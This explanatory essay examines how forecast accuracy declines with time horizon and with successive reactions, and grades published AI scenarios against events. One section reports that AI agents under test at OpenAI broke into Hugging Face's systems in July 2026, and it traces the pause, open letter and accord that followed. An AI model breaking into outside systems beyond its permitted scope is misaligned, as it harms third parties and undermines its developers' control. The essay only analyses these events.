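A larger problem is that history happened only once, and in a quiet period people who expect little to happen will look skilful whether or not they understand why it is quiet. In 1997 the researchers also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave 5 per cent for the next ten years and the others gave 13 per cent. There was no such attack, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging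 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions against 0.73 for the others.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. The curve implies that nuclear forecasters would still do better than always answering 50 per cent after a century, and that border forecasters would lose their advantage just after 50 years. The projection rests on only three horizons, and a constant 50 per cent is easy to beat when events are rare.

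Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and most at 25 years. The proposed explanation is that long-range forecasters disagree mostly because of random error, which averaging cancels, and less because each knows something different.

### Adding up risk over many years

A forecast for 25 years has to fit with the same person's forecast for five. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

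1 − (1 − f)^T

Here 1 − f is the chance that the event doesn't happen in one period, and (1 − f)^T is the chance that it doesn't happen in any of the T periods. This is how a risk of 1 per cent a year became 63 per cent over a century in Harms's example.

People who don't use the formula tend to either add or average the yearly risks. Adding 1 per cent a year gives 100 per cent for the century, which is too high because it counts a future with two events twice. People are tempted to add because it works well for small totals. Ten years at 1 per cent add up to 10 per cent, close to the correct answer of 9.6. Averaging gives 1 per cent for the century, which ignores the length of time.

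Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters' longer-range answers better matched a compounding formula or simple addition. Under the formula, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.2 within five years should give it 0.36 within ten and 0.67 within 25. Addition would give 0.4 and 1. The answers differed from the formula by 0.08 on average and from addition by 0.10. Among people whose 5-year forecast was 0.1 or more, most gave longer-range forecasts that were too low, as if they had anchored on their first number. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

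For example, the table compares each group's average forecasts of nuclear war with the values the formula gives when we start from that group's 10-year figure.

| Horizon | Specialists' forecast | Formula | Non-specialists' forecast | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

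The specialists' answers are close to the formula, but the non-specialists' answers rise much too slowly to match it. Part of that mismatch may not be an error, because the formula overestimates when it starts from the average answer of people who disagree widely, as the non-specialists did. Some non-specialists may also have expected the danger to fade.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of the event over a century is half of 87 per cent, or about 43 per cent, instead of 63 per cent. This is another effect of a common cause, because every year without the event is evidence that the risk is zero.

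For AI, the assumption that an event's yearly chance stays constant is often weak. If a testing law has a 15 per cent chance of passing each year, it has a 39 per cent chance of passing within three years. But the yearly chance would not stay at 15 per cent if criminals shut down a hospital network in the first year.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

The many long-range forecasts that people published in the twentieth century probably can't make up for such a small sample. Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, partly because of vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a baseline.

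Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers working for Open Philanthropy found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts. When one method seemed to beat another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

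He commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent, but the new study also had problems. It treated every forecast as a claim about the year something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts in many cases. A proper experiment would compare several methods on many questions and take at least ten years to give results.

Without such an experiment, the debate mostly consists of optimists citing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists citing famous failures. Muehlhauser considered Tetlock's research the nearest thing to a fair test, but he doubted how well it applied to his own organisation, a grantmaker. Tetlock's questions were carefully worded and let forecasters start from a base rate, whereas a grantmaker's staff write their own questions quickly, often about things that have never happened before. Forecasts about AI regulation and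 incidents have much the same problem.

### The first year

There is far more evidence on shorter horizons. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that Tetlock and others ran for an American intelligence research agency, were made one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that shows how accuracy changed as questions approached their closing dates. Accuracy here is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

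About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly as well as chance, while the project's most accurate participants, called superforecasters, did substantially better. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125 days, so nearly all of their improvement came in the last four months. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. Muehlhauser thinks the chart is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly beyond a year, though it contains no data on that.

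The late improvement comes partly from how people word such questions. If the question is "Will the legislature pass a testing law by the end of 2028?" and the chance is 2 per cent in every month, the right forecast with 24 months left is 38 per cent, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If there is still no law with one month left, the right forecast is 2 per cent and the expected score is 0.02. The forecaster has learned nothing new about any future month, but the question is easier because most of the period it covers has passed.

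### Why longer questions can look easier

Two public websites, used mostly by hobbyists, offer many more forecasts. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, all on yes-or-no questions. The forecasts reached up to nearly four years ahead on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. But half the forecasts on each site reached no more than about four months ahead, so they provide much less evidence about accuracy over years than over weeks.

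When niplav pooled all the forecasts, accuracy was almost unrelated to the horizon. The correlation between horizon and Brier score (higher is worse) was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

On the same question, however, earlier forecasts were generally worse than later ones on both sites. How much worse is unclear, because the straight lines niplav fitted give impossible Brier scores, above 1, for forecasts made more than a year before the question was settled. Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance were also inconclusive. Curves fitted to all the forecasts together gave anywhere from less than a day to 18 years, and curves fitted to each question separately gave averages from about four years to far longer than the age of the universe.

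When whole questions are compared, however, those that stayed open longer on PredictionBook received slightly better forecasts. The correlation between time open and Brier score was only −0.05, and niplav estimated that an extra year improved the average score by about 0.008. Metaculus, which had only 557 settled questions, showed no detectable relationship.

Forecasts on each question get worse as they reach further ahead, yet longer questions do slightly better. The invented scores below show how both can be true.

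| Brier score | Two years before | One year before | Three months before | One month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a country's population pass 50 million? | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Will the government win a close vote? | not yet asked | not yet asked | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Average of all forecasts | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

On each question, forecasts improve as the date approaches. But the population question is easier and runs longer, so averaging across the questions makes forecasts from a year or two away look better than those from the last three months. Statisticians call this *Simpson's paradox*.

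People tend to ask long-range questions about things that change slowly or follow known laws, such as populations, the climate and the movement of planets. Short-range questions are more often about markets and elections. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a similar explanation from Prieto's 2022 analysis of forecasts by a grantmaker's staff, which also found that accuracy varied little with how far ahead the forecasts reached. Prieto suspected that the staff avoided long-range forecasts about things that looked hopelessly uncertain.

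Rethink Priorities avoided this problem by comparing predictions of the same result made different lengths of time ahead. It used a statistical model to predict the later results of eight randomised trials from their earlier results. The trials tested programmes such as cash grants and deworming in poorer countries. For example, one can predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from the first two years of data, a horizon of eight years, or from the first six, a horizon of four.

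Forecast error grew slowly over horizons of 1 to 20 years, and the growth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is encouraging for forecasts of a programme's average effect on many households, but it is weak evidence about laws and incidents, which depend on a few decisions by a few people.

Rethink Priorities also describes how to adjust for forecasts becoming noisier with distance, by moving each forecast towards what one would have believed without it. The forecast gets a weight of V / (V + N), where V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of that earlier belief and N is the variance of the forecast's error. When the two are equal, the forecast counts for half. Extending the trend from the trials in a straight line, Rethink Priorities finds that a forecast would keep a tenth of its weight after 1,600 years. That figure depends heavily on the assumption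 that a straight line fitted to 20 years of data continues to hold.

### From borders to AI

Some AI developments resemble the spread of nuclear weapons. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and the chips and data centres they need are slow to build and hard to hide. A law usually goes through visible stages before it takes effect. Someone who follows these preparations closely may keep an advantage for years, as the nuclear specialists did. Incidents often give no such warning, and for many kinds there may be no specialists who can forecast them better than an informed outsider.

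Borders change much more slowly than AI, though. The 40 borders had nine changes in 25 years, or about 1 per cent a year for each border. If a type of AI event has a 23 per cent chance of happening in any one year, a forecast one year ahead starts with as much uncertainty as the border forecasts had at 25 years. The nuclear results are therefore not evidence that AI forecasts are any good at 25 years, or even at five.

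AI also lacks the stable rates that helped these forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of events suddenly changes. They also say the best forecasters might lose the most accuracy, because their answers came closest to the formula for a constant risk. A jump in the speed of AI progress would be such a change and would affect many forecasts at once. One surprise could spoil only a few of the nuclear forecasts, because the countries on that list made mostly separate decisions (Pakistan's tests, which followed India's, are the obvious exception).

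For a chain of releases, laws and incidents over eighteen months, the Good Judgment Project is probably a better guide than the 25-year study, because its questions covered events that could change within months. Judging by its chart, an ordinary forecaster's probabilities for the last events in such a chain may be no more useful than a base rate, though a proven forecaster's may still be more useful.

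Results from public forecasting sites probably overstate accuracy, because forecasters can skip questions that are too hard to predict. A hospital that needs to know whether someone will attack its network next year can't switch to an easier question.

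## Does each round of reaction make the next event harder to forecast?

Tetlock and colleagues measured how accuracy changed over years, but two periods of the same length can contain very different numbers of reactions. Eighteen months might include three rounds of reaction, as in the invented chain, or thirty.

A simple model separates the effect of reactions from the effect of time. Suppose a company and a regulator take turns, each move is either strict or lax, and the company has just made a strict one. In one version, each actor has an 80 per cent chance of matching the previous move, so the regulator's reply has an 80 per cent chance of being strict. The company's next move is strict if both actors match (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both switch (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives a 68 per cent chance. In the other version, a law leaves the actors little choice, and each move has a 90 per cent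 chance of being strict regardless of the previous move.

| Moves after the known one | Chance of a strict move if actors match each other | Chance of a strict move if a law binds them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 68% | 90% |
| 3 | 61% | 90% |
| 4 | 56% | 90% |

The forecast gets worse with every round if the actors match each other, though by less each time, while extra rounds make no difference if the law binds them. Whether the four moves take a week or four years matters only if the actors start responding differently, as they may over four years because of an election or a new chief executive.

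The decline applies only to forecasts made before the sequence starts. Someone who waits to see each reaction can predict the next with 80 per cent confidence, so once the third has happened, the fourth is no harder to forecast than the first was.

### More branches and hidden intentions

If each actor has three possible replies, there are three paths after one round, nine after two and 81 after four. In practice, several actors reply at once, including some that no forecaster was watching. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts open AI models and datasets. Later that month, over 40 organisations, many of them businesses, joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company Nvidia had started. According to the newsletter Platformer, the group grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's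 or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI and the regulators would have missed this reaction.

In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues argue that AI forecasts often neglect this kind of adaptation. They cite a conference where economists modelled how existing economic structures would respond to AI but paid less attention to how those structures might change. They are promoting their own simulation tool, so they have a reason to stress this weakness. Part of their evidence for simulation is that AI agents, given interviews with 1,052 people, reproduced about 85 per cent of those people's survey answers. That is probably much easier than predicting how a company will respond to a rival.

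Actors also hide their intentions. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development until it has better controls if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it, so anyone forecasting a pause lacked the most important fact, which was whether the level had been reached.

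Outsiders may not know why someone acted, even afterwards. When staff at several AI companies published an open letter on 28 July, the name of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was missing at first and appeared later. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests either that he held back to avoid pressuring his employees or that the organisers kept him out of it until publication. These explanations would lead to different forecasts of what he would do next.

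### Small decisions with large effects

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the break-in over six days, though no law required it to. The researchers published a 91-page report, and Platformer describes shocked messages spreading within hours. If OpenAI had refused, people would have had no such report to react to.

The best-known study of small differences growing into large ones comes from weather forecasting. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried to repeat part of a computer simulation by typing in figures from an earlier printout, which showed three decimal places where the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one at first, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. At that rate, an error grows about 1,000-fold in 40 days, so starting with figures ten times as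 precise would gain a forecaster only about 13 days.

Lorenz's work on weather is only an analogy for AI events. He could measure how errors grow by running the same equations twice from slightly different starting points, but nobody has such equations for legislatures and companies, or knows whether errors double with each round of reaction. People, unlike the atmosphere, can also notice and correct mistakes. Even in weather, some things stay predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a particular day two months ahead, but we can predict that winter will be colder than summer.

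Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran an experiment with people, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website let 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how many people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could compare how eight histories developed from the same starting point.

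The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. If a song got 5 per cent of downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another, the difference was 3 percentage points. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group at random into two halves. In both experiments, shares differed more between the worlds than between the halves, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

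The two experiments differed in how strongly the website drew attention to popular songs. The first showed the songs in random order, and participants in the eight worlds had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular one. The second ranked songs by downloads, which raised that chance to almost 50 per cent. Salganik and Watts report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009) that unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

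The independent group and the eight worlds ran over the same period, 69 days in the first experiment and 83 in the second, so elapsed time can't explain the gap between them. But the results did not keep getting less predictable as reactions accumulated. Salganik and colleagues found that their measure of unpredictability stayed fairly stable as hundreds more people joined each world. This is probably because one more download makes much less difference when a song already has a hundred than when it has two.

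The songs' appeal also limited how much their success could differ between worlds. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, though almost any other result was possible. In a third experiment, with 2,930 older and more international participants, seeing other people's choices again made the results less predictable, but apparently by less than in the second. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because these participants listened to about twice as many songs each, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

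Choosing a free song is very different from responding to a rival or a regulator, because nobody in the experiment was trying to outwit anyone. The researchers also measured how much the worlds differed, but did not ask anyone to forecast the winners. Still, a forecaster who knew exactly how much people liked each song could not have predicted precisely how successful it would be in any one world.

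### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can itself provoke a reaction. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers may choose it and make it busy. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a prediction that affects what it predicts. A forecast can also make itself come true. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment in which 12,207 participants were shown an inverted popularity ranking for songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

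Suppose a government agency publishes the probability that criminals will shut down a hospital network this year. If the agency publishes nothing, the risk is 60 per cent. Each ten points in the published figure persuade hospitals to make enough repairs to cut the risk by five points. If the published probability is p, the actual risk is then

g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If the agency publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, the risk falls to 30 per cent and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 40 per cent is right, because the risk is then also 40 per cent. A correct forecast is a *fixed point*, a value p for which the resulting risk, g(p), equals p.

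In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not generally be accurate, because people would act on them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate forecast can still exist. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that their argument needs only a continuous response, meaning a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

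Real responses to forecasts can change abruptly. Hospitals might ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, leaving the risk of an attack at 60 per cent, but make urgent repairs at 50 per cent or above, cutting the risk to 20 per cent. No single forecast would then be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can get round this by choosing at random between forecasts. Each year, the agency could give itself a three-in-four chance of publishing 49 per cent and a one-in-four chance of publishing 50 per cent. Attacks would then happen in half of all years on average, close to what it forecast.

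The method needs many similar cases to learn how people respond to forecasts, but a forecaster of the first AI testing law has only one.

Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose legislators support bills they expect to pass, so that a bill's chance of passing always equals the published forecast. A forecaster who publishes 50 per cent for every bill will be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Publishing 100 per cent for every bill would also be calibrated and would earn a perfect score of 0, but only because the forecasts lead legislators to pass every bill.

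Scores can also penalise useful warnings. If a forecaster publishes a 60 per cent chance of an attack and hospitals then prevent it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, even though it may have done more good than any accurate forecast could have.

### When reactions make forecasting easier

Some reactions narrow the range of outcomes. A deadline limits when actors can respond, so a forecaster who knows the date only has to predict whether they will meet it. Incentives can also make the response predictable. Experts told Nolan that no AI company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. If they are right, a single company should rarely pause for long, regardless of recent events.

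Physical limits also slow some reactions. A company can answer a rival's announcement within a day, but it can't build a large data centre in a month. Its computing power next month will depend mostly on what it has already built, however many rounds of announcements follow.

Some reactions also lead different sequences of events to the same outcome. In the summer of 2026, two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. It then restored access. A forecaster who predicted only that the models would be available at the end of July would have been right without foreseeing the interruption.

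### From a break-in to an accord

The evidence supports only some of the apparent causal links between events in the months after the Hugging Face break-in.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the break-in was "unprecedented", which means there was no base rate for exactly this event. In June, a forecaster could have estimated the probability that some AI system under test would cause harm outside its own company that year, but could hardly have predicted the victim or the month.

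OpenAI described its first steps as responses, telling reporters that "following the incident" it had deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. It also promised a technical report. These steps were easy to predict once OpenAI had admitted its part, especially the report, because the company had announced it.

The link to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all working at companies that build advanced models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development if that became necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praises the letter for separating this groundwork from a call to slow down immediately.

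Nolan writes that the letter came "in the wake of" the break-in, and that the incident seems to have caused widespread alarm. But Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the signatories' main concern as companies coming close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow this process deliberately. A forecaster could therefore have expected a public appeal on the subject even without the break-in, though probably not one with so many senior people from rival companies. By 2 August Willison (2026) was quoting a count of 1,324 signatories. As in the music experiment, later signatories could see who had signed before them, but here there was no comparison group that couldn't.

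On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which links the pause to the break-in but does not show that the break-in was the only reason. The company's promise to pause at the "critical" level made some kind of pause foreseeable in July, but its length and scope were much harder to predict.

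Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Its title repeats the letter's phrase, and he had signed the letter, but that doesn't prove that the letter or the break-in prompted the essay. He had been making a related case since before the break-in. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from June, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello. Anyone who had read it could have expected another call for action. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did respond directly to the September essay. The news agency ANI reported that he agreed with Amodei and promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments, letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

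On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord came after the letter and the essay, but there is little evidence that it responded to either. The letter's signatories had asked for international tools to slow development, which differ from company audits, though outside auditors do resemble the outside evaluators that Amodei wanted. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gives another reason for the companies' promises, the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

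A forecaster could have considered a voluntary agreement more likely than a law, since an agreement needs no vote in Congress and seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. Any forecast of the date and exact terms would have been close to a guess.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies promised to have an outside auditor and a team of their own to check that their models are safe by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. In September, a forecaster could have expected some follow-up meeting but would have had to guess these dates. Since the meeting, the main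 uncertainty has been whether the companies will keep their promises.

Events in this chain were easiest to forecast when somebody had already made a public commitment, and hardest when rivals or politicians had to agree. But picking out a chain afterwards makes it look more predictable than it was, because it omits the many reactions that led to no further events. The chain also can't show whether accuracy fell with each round, since nobody recorded a forecast for every event in advance.

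### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured how the accuracy of AI forecasts changes with the number of rounds of reaction. Researchers could measure this by asking questions that all close on the same date but require different numbers of reactions. For example, every question in the following set would be asked on 1 January and close on 31 December.

| Reactions needed | Question |
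|---|---|
| 0 | Will the company open the data centre it is already building? |
| 1 | Will the regulator fine the company for last month's incident? |
| 2 | Will the company appeal against such a fine? |
| 3 | Will a court suspend the fine after an appeal? |

The researchers would have to count the reactions before the outcomes are known. Counting them afterwards would bias the result, because people notice and write about the chains that kept going.

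The researchers would also have to allow for base rates. If each of three reactions has a 50 per cent chance of following the one before, the court suspends the fine in 12.5 per cent of cases. Someone who always answers 12.5 per cent would get an expected Brier score of 0.11, while someone who always answers 50 per cent to the single-reaction question would get 0.25. The longer chain would look easier to forecast only because its last event is rarer. To avoid this, they could choose questions with similar base rates, or measure how far forecasters beat the base rate on each.

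The test would need about 250 questions in each of the two groups to detect a difference of 0.05 in average score, if scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2. This assumes the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more questions if many of their outcomes shared a common cause.

A cheaper version could use old questions from public forecasting sites. People who don't know the outcomes would count the reactions each question required, and the researchers would compare forecasts made the same number of days before each question closed. Groups could also role-play the same crisis, some with two moves and others with six in the same amount of time, while outsiders forecast how each game will end.

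## How well have year-by-year AI scenarios held up?

Nobody seems to have run either test, but published AI scenarios provide a rougher one. They specify events, dates and reactions in advance, and many of the dates have now passed.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has the longest record, because he published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote each year as a continuation of the last, so a mistake about 2023 could also make the predictions for 2024, 2025 and 2026 wrong.

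### The first three years

In 2025 Jonny Spicer graded the years 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Clearly wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78 per cent to 50 and then to 44. The last column corrects a mistake in Spicer's addition. He printed totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which would make 33 predictions instead of 35. He may have left out the two predictions that he missed and an AI model found. Both were about 2022, the year with one partly correct and one wrong prediction. If those are the two that the model found, every 2022 prediction that Spicer found himself was fully correct.

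Predictions for later years were less accurate, as one would expect, but the sample is small. If predictions for 2022 and 2024 had been equally likely to come true, a gap this large in favour of 2022 would still have occurred by chance about one time in nine. The predictions for later years may also have been bolder. Spicer rated every clearly wrong prediction at least 3 out of 5 for difficulty, meaning that it was speculative when Kokotajlo made it.

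The grades are rough too. Spicer mostly relied on intuition and finished in about an hour. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, who had not checked every prediction carefully. An AI model also graded the 2022 and 2023 predictions, and its scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model had no web search, so the difference is weak evidence about whose scores were right.

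People can also judge the same prediction differently. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of the year before, and Spicer put this among the three most impressive predictions. In an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

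The clearest failures were about chips and public enthusiasm. Kokotajlo expected "lots of new fabs" (chip factories) to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer found seven that had opened since 2022. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo also expected the hype to fade and growth in chatbot users to slow in 2024. The specific technical claims seemed to Spicer to hold up better than the claims about society.

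### The right agents by the wrong route

Nobody appears to have published an item-by-item grading of the scenario's last two years. In Collier's interview, from early 2026, Kokotajlo says he correctly predicted that by 2025 AI agents would browse the web, use a computer and work for long periods. He also considers his prediction that "the age of the AI assistant" would dawn in 2026 correct, though the year had barely begun.

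However, the agents did not come about in the way he described. He had expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used mathematics, coding and web research problems. An AI did learn to play Diplomacy well, but that was in 2022, years before the agents appeared. A grader would therefore count the 2025 prediction as a hit if judging only the endpoint, but as a miss if judging the whole path.

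Kokotajlo says he should have roughly estimated the costs and revenue. Processing the images in a video game costs a lot, and a chatbot that plays Minecraft with its users would bring in little extra revenue.

Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda shows how an early mistake can make later predictions wrong too. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to spread from 2024 and, by 2026, to split the internet into separate systems for different political camps. He now thinks he was probably wrong about the propaganda, although he says it could be more common than it looks because the people who run bot networks don't publish figures. Without widespread AI propaganda, there was much less to drive the split. Some political groups did move to their own social networks, but he concedes that they didn't need AI to make them do so.

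Other mistakes were underestimates. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, but he says the number is already in the billions. He also thinks he was somewhat lucky to get so many exact years right.

### How a constant pace produces growing delays

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) again proceeds one period at a time, but it includes many more figures, which graders can use to calculate a pace multiplier.

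If the multiplier m stays constant, an event forecast for h months ahead happens after h / m months. It is therefore late by

h × (1/m − 1)

The table shows the delays for the two main estimates of the pace of AI 2027, about 0.65 in February 2026 and about 0.75 that summer.

| Forecast horizon | Delay at 0.65 | Delay at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
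| 24 months | 13 months | 8 months |

A short delay in the first few months can make a scenario look more accurate than it is. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events the scenario placed in August 2025 had mostly happened by the end of September, and called them late "by weeks, not months". One reader replied that August was only about four months after publication, so a delay of a few weeks already meant progress was 20 to 25 per cent slower than predicted. The writer agreed and calculated that, at this slower pace, the most dramatic events would come about 26 months after publication instead of 21.

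A constant pace is a strong assumption, because the scenario relies on AI speeding up AI research. If that speed-up comes late, the stages that depend on it could be delayed by more than the multiplier implies. AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it adds further delay to its projections for the later stages.

### Where 0.65 and 0.75 come from

The February figure of 0.65 is one of several averages that AI Futures Project calculated, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. An event due in 24 months would arrive 17 months late at the lowest average and five months late at the highest. The choice of average alone can therefore move the expected date by a year.

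In its summer update, AI Futures Project put the pace at 0.70 to 0.90 and used 0.75 as its main figure. If the pace was 0.65 over the first ten months and 0.75 over the first sixteen, it must have been about 0.92 over the last six. But AI Futures Project had also changed its method by dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had been a bad miss. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

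The lowest score in February was for AI software R&D uplift, the group's term for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own work on software. It had progressed at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. According to the blog Second Thoughts, this was the most important part of the forecast, since the later stages depend on AI accelerating its own development.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was so low mainly because they had changed their estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, say they first thought AI was making research 10 per cent faster in April 2025 and predicted that this would rise to 30 per cent. They later decide that the April figure was really zero and that the current figure is 14 per cent. The increase is then 4 of the predicted 20 points if measured from the old starting point, a pace of 0.2, but 14 points if measured from the new one, a pace of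 0.7.

This is a fair explanation of the speed, but a lower starting point still means a later arrival. Uplift is also impossible to observe directly. According to AI Futures Project's summary of the evidence, a study by the research organisation METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this estimate was too low. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding.

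A scenario may run too fast even if its writer judges each step well. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that a step can be only a little quicker than expected, because its duration can't fall below zero, but it can be much slower. Suppose each of six steps has a 15 per cent chance of taking one month, a 50 per cent chance of taking two, and a 35 per cent chance of taking six. A writer who picks the most likely duration for every step will describe a sequence lasting 12 months. The average duration is 19.5 months, which is about 0.62 times the scenario's pace.

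Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore expected events to be slower than the scenario more often than faster.

### What came early and what came late

The table compares some of AI 2027's predictions with what happened. Most of the outcomes come from AI Futures Project's two gradings. The computer-use result comes from the autumn 2025 check, and the information on the military contract and the restricted model comes from *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by the forecasting company FutureSearch.

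| Prediction | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | Late: best score was 74.5% |
| 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use | August 2025 | About a month late: 62% in September and 70% in October, on a revised test |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | 2025 | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Late: October 2025 |
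| US military increases its contracts with the leading company | Early 2026 | Early, if Anthropic's $200 million contract of July 2025 counts |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | Wrong: 0–2 months |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by that summer |
| Company keeps a powerful model from the public | January 2027 | Early: April 2026 |

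Some of these verdicts depend on when the grading was done. AI Futures Project scored company valuations at 44 per cent of the predicted pace in February, but a few months later Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuations were about on trend. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $1 trillion in April 2026, and by then private trades put both OpenAI and Anthropic near that figure.

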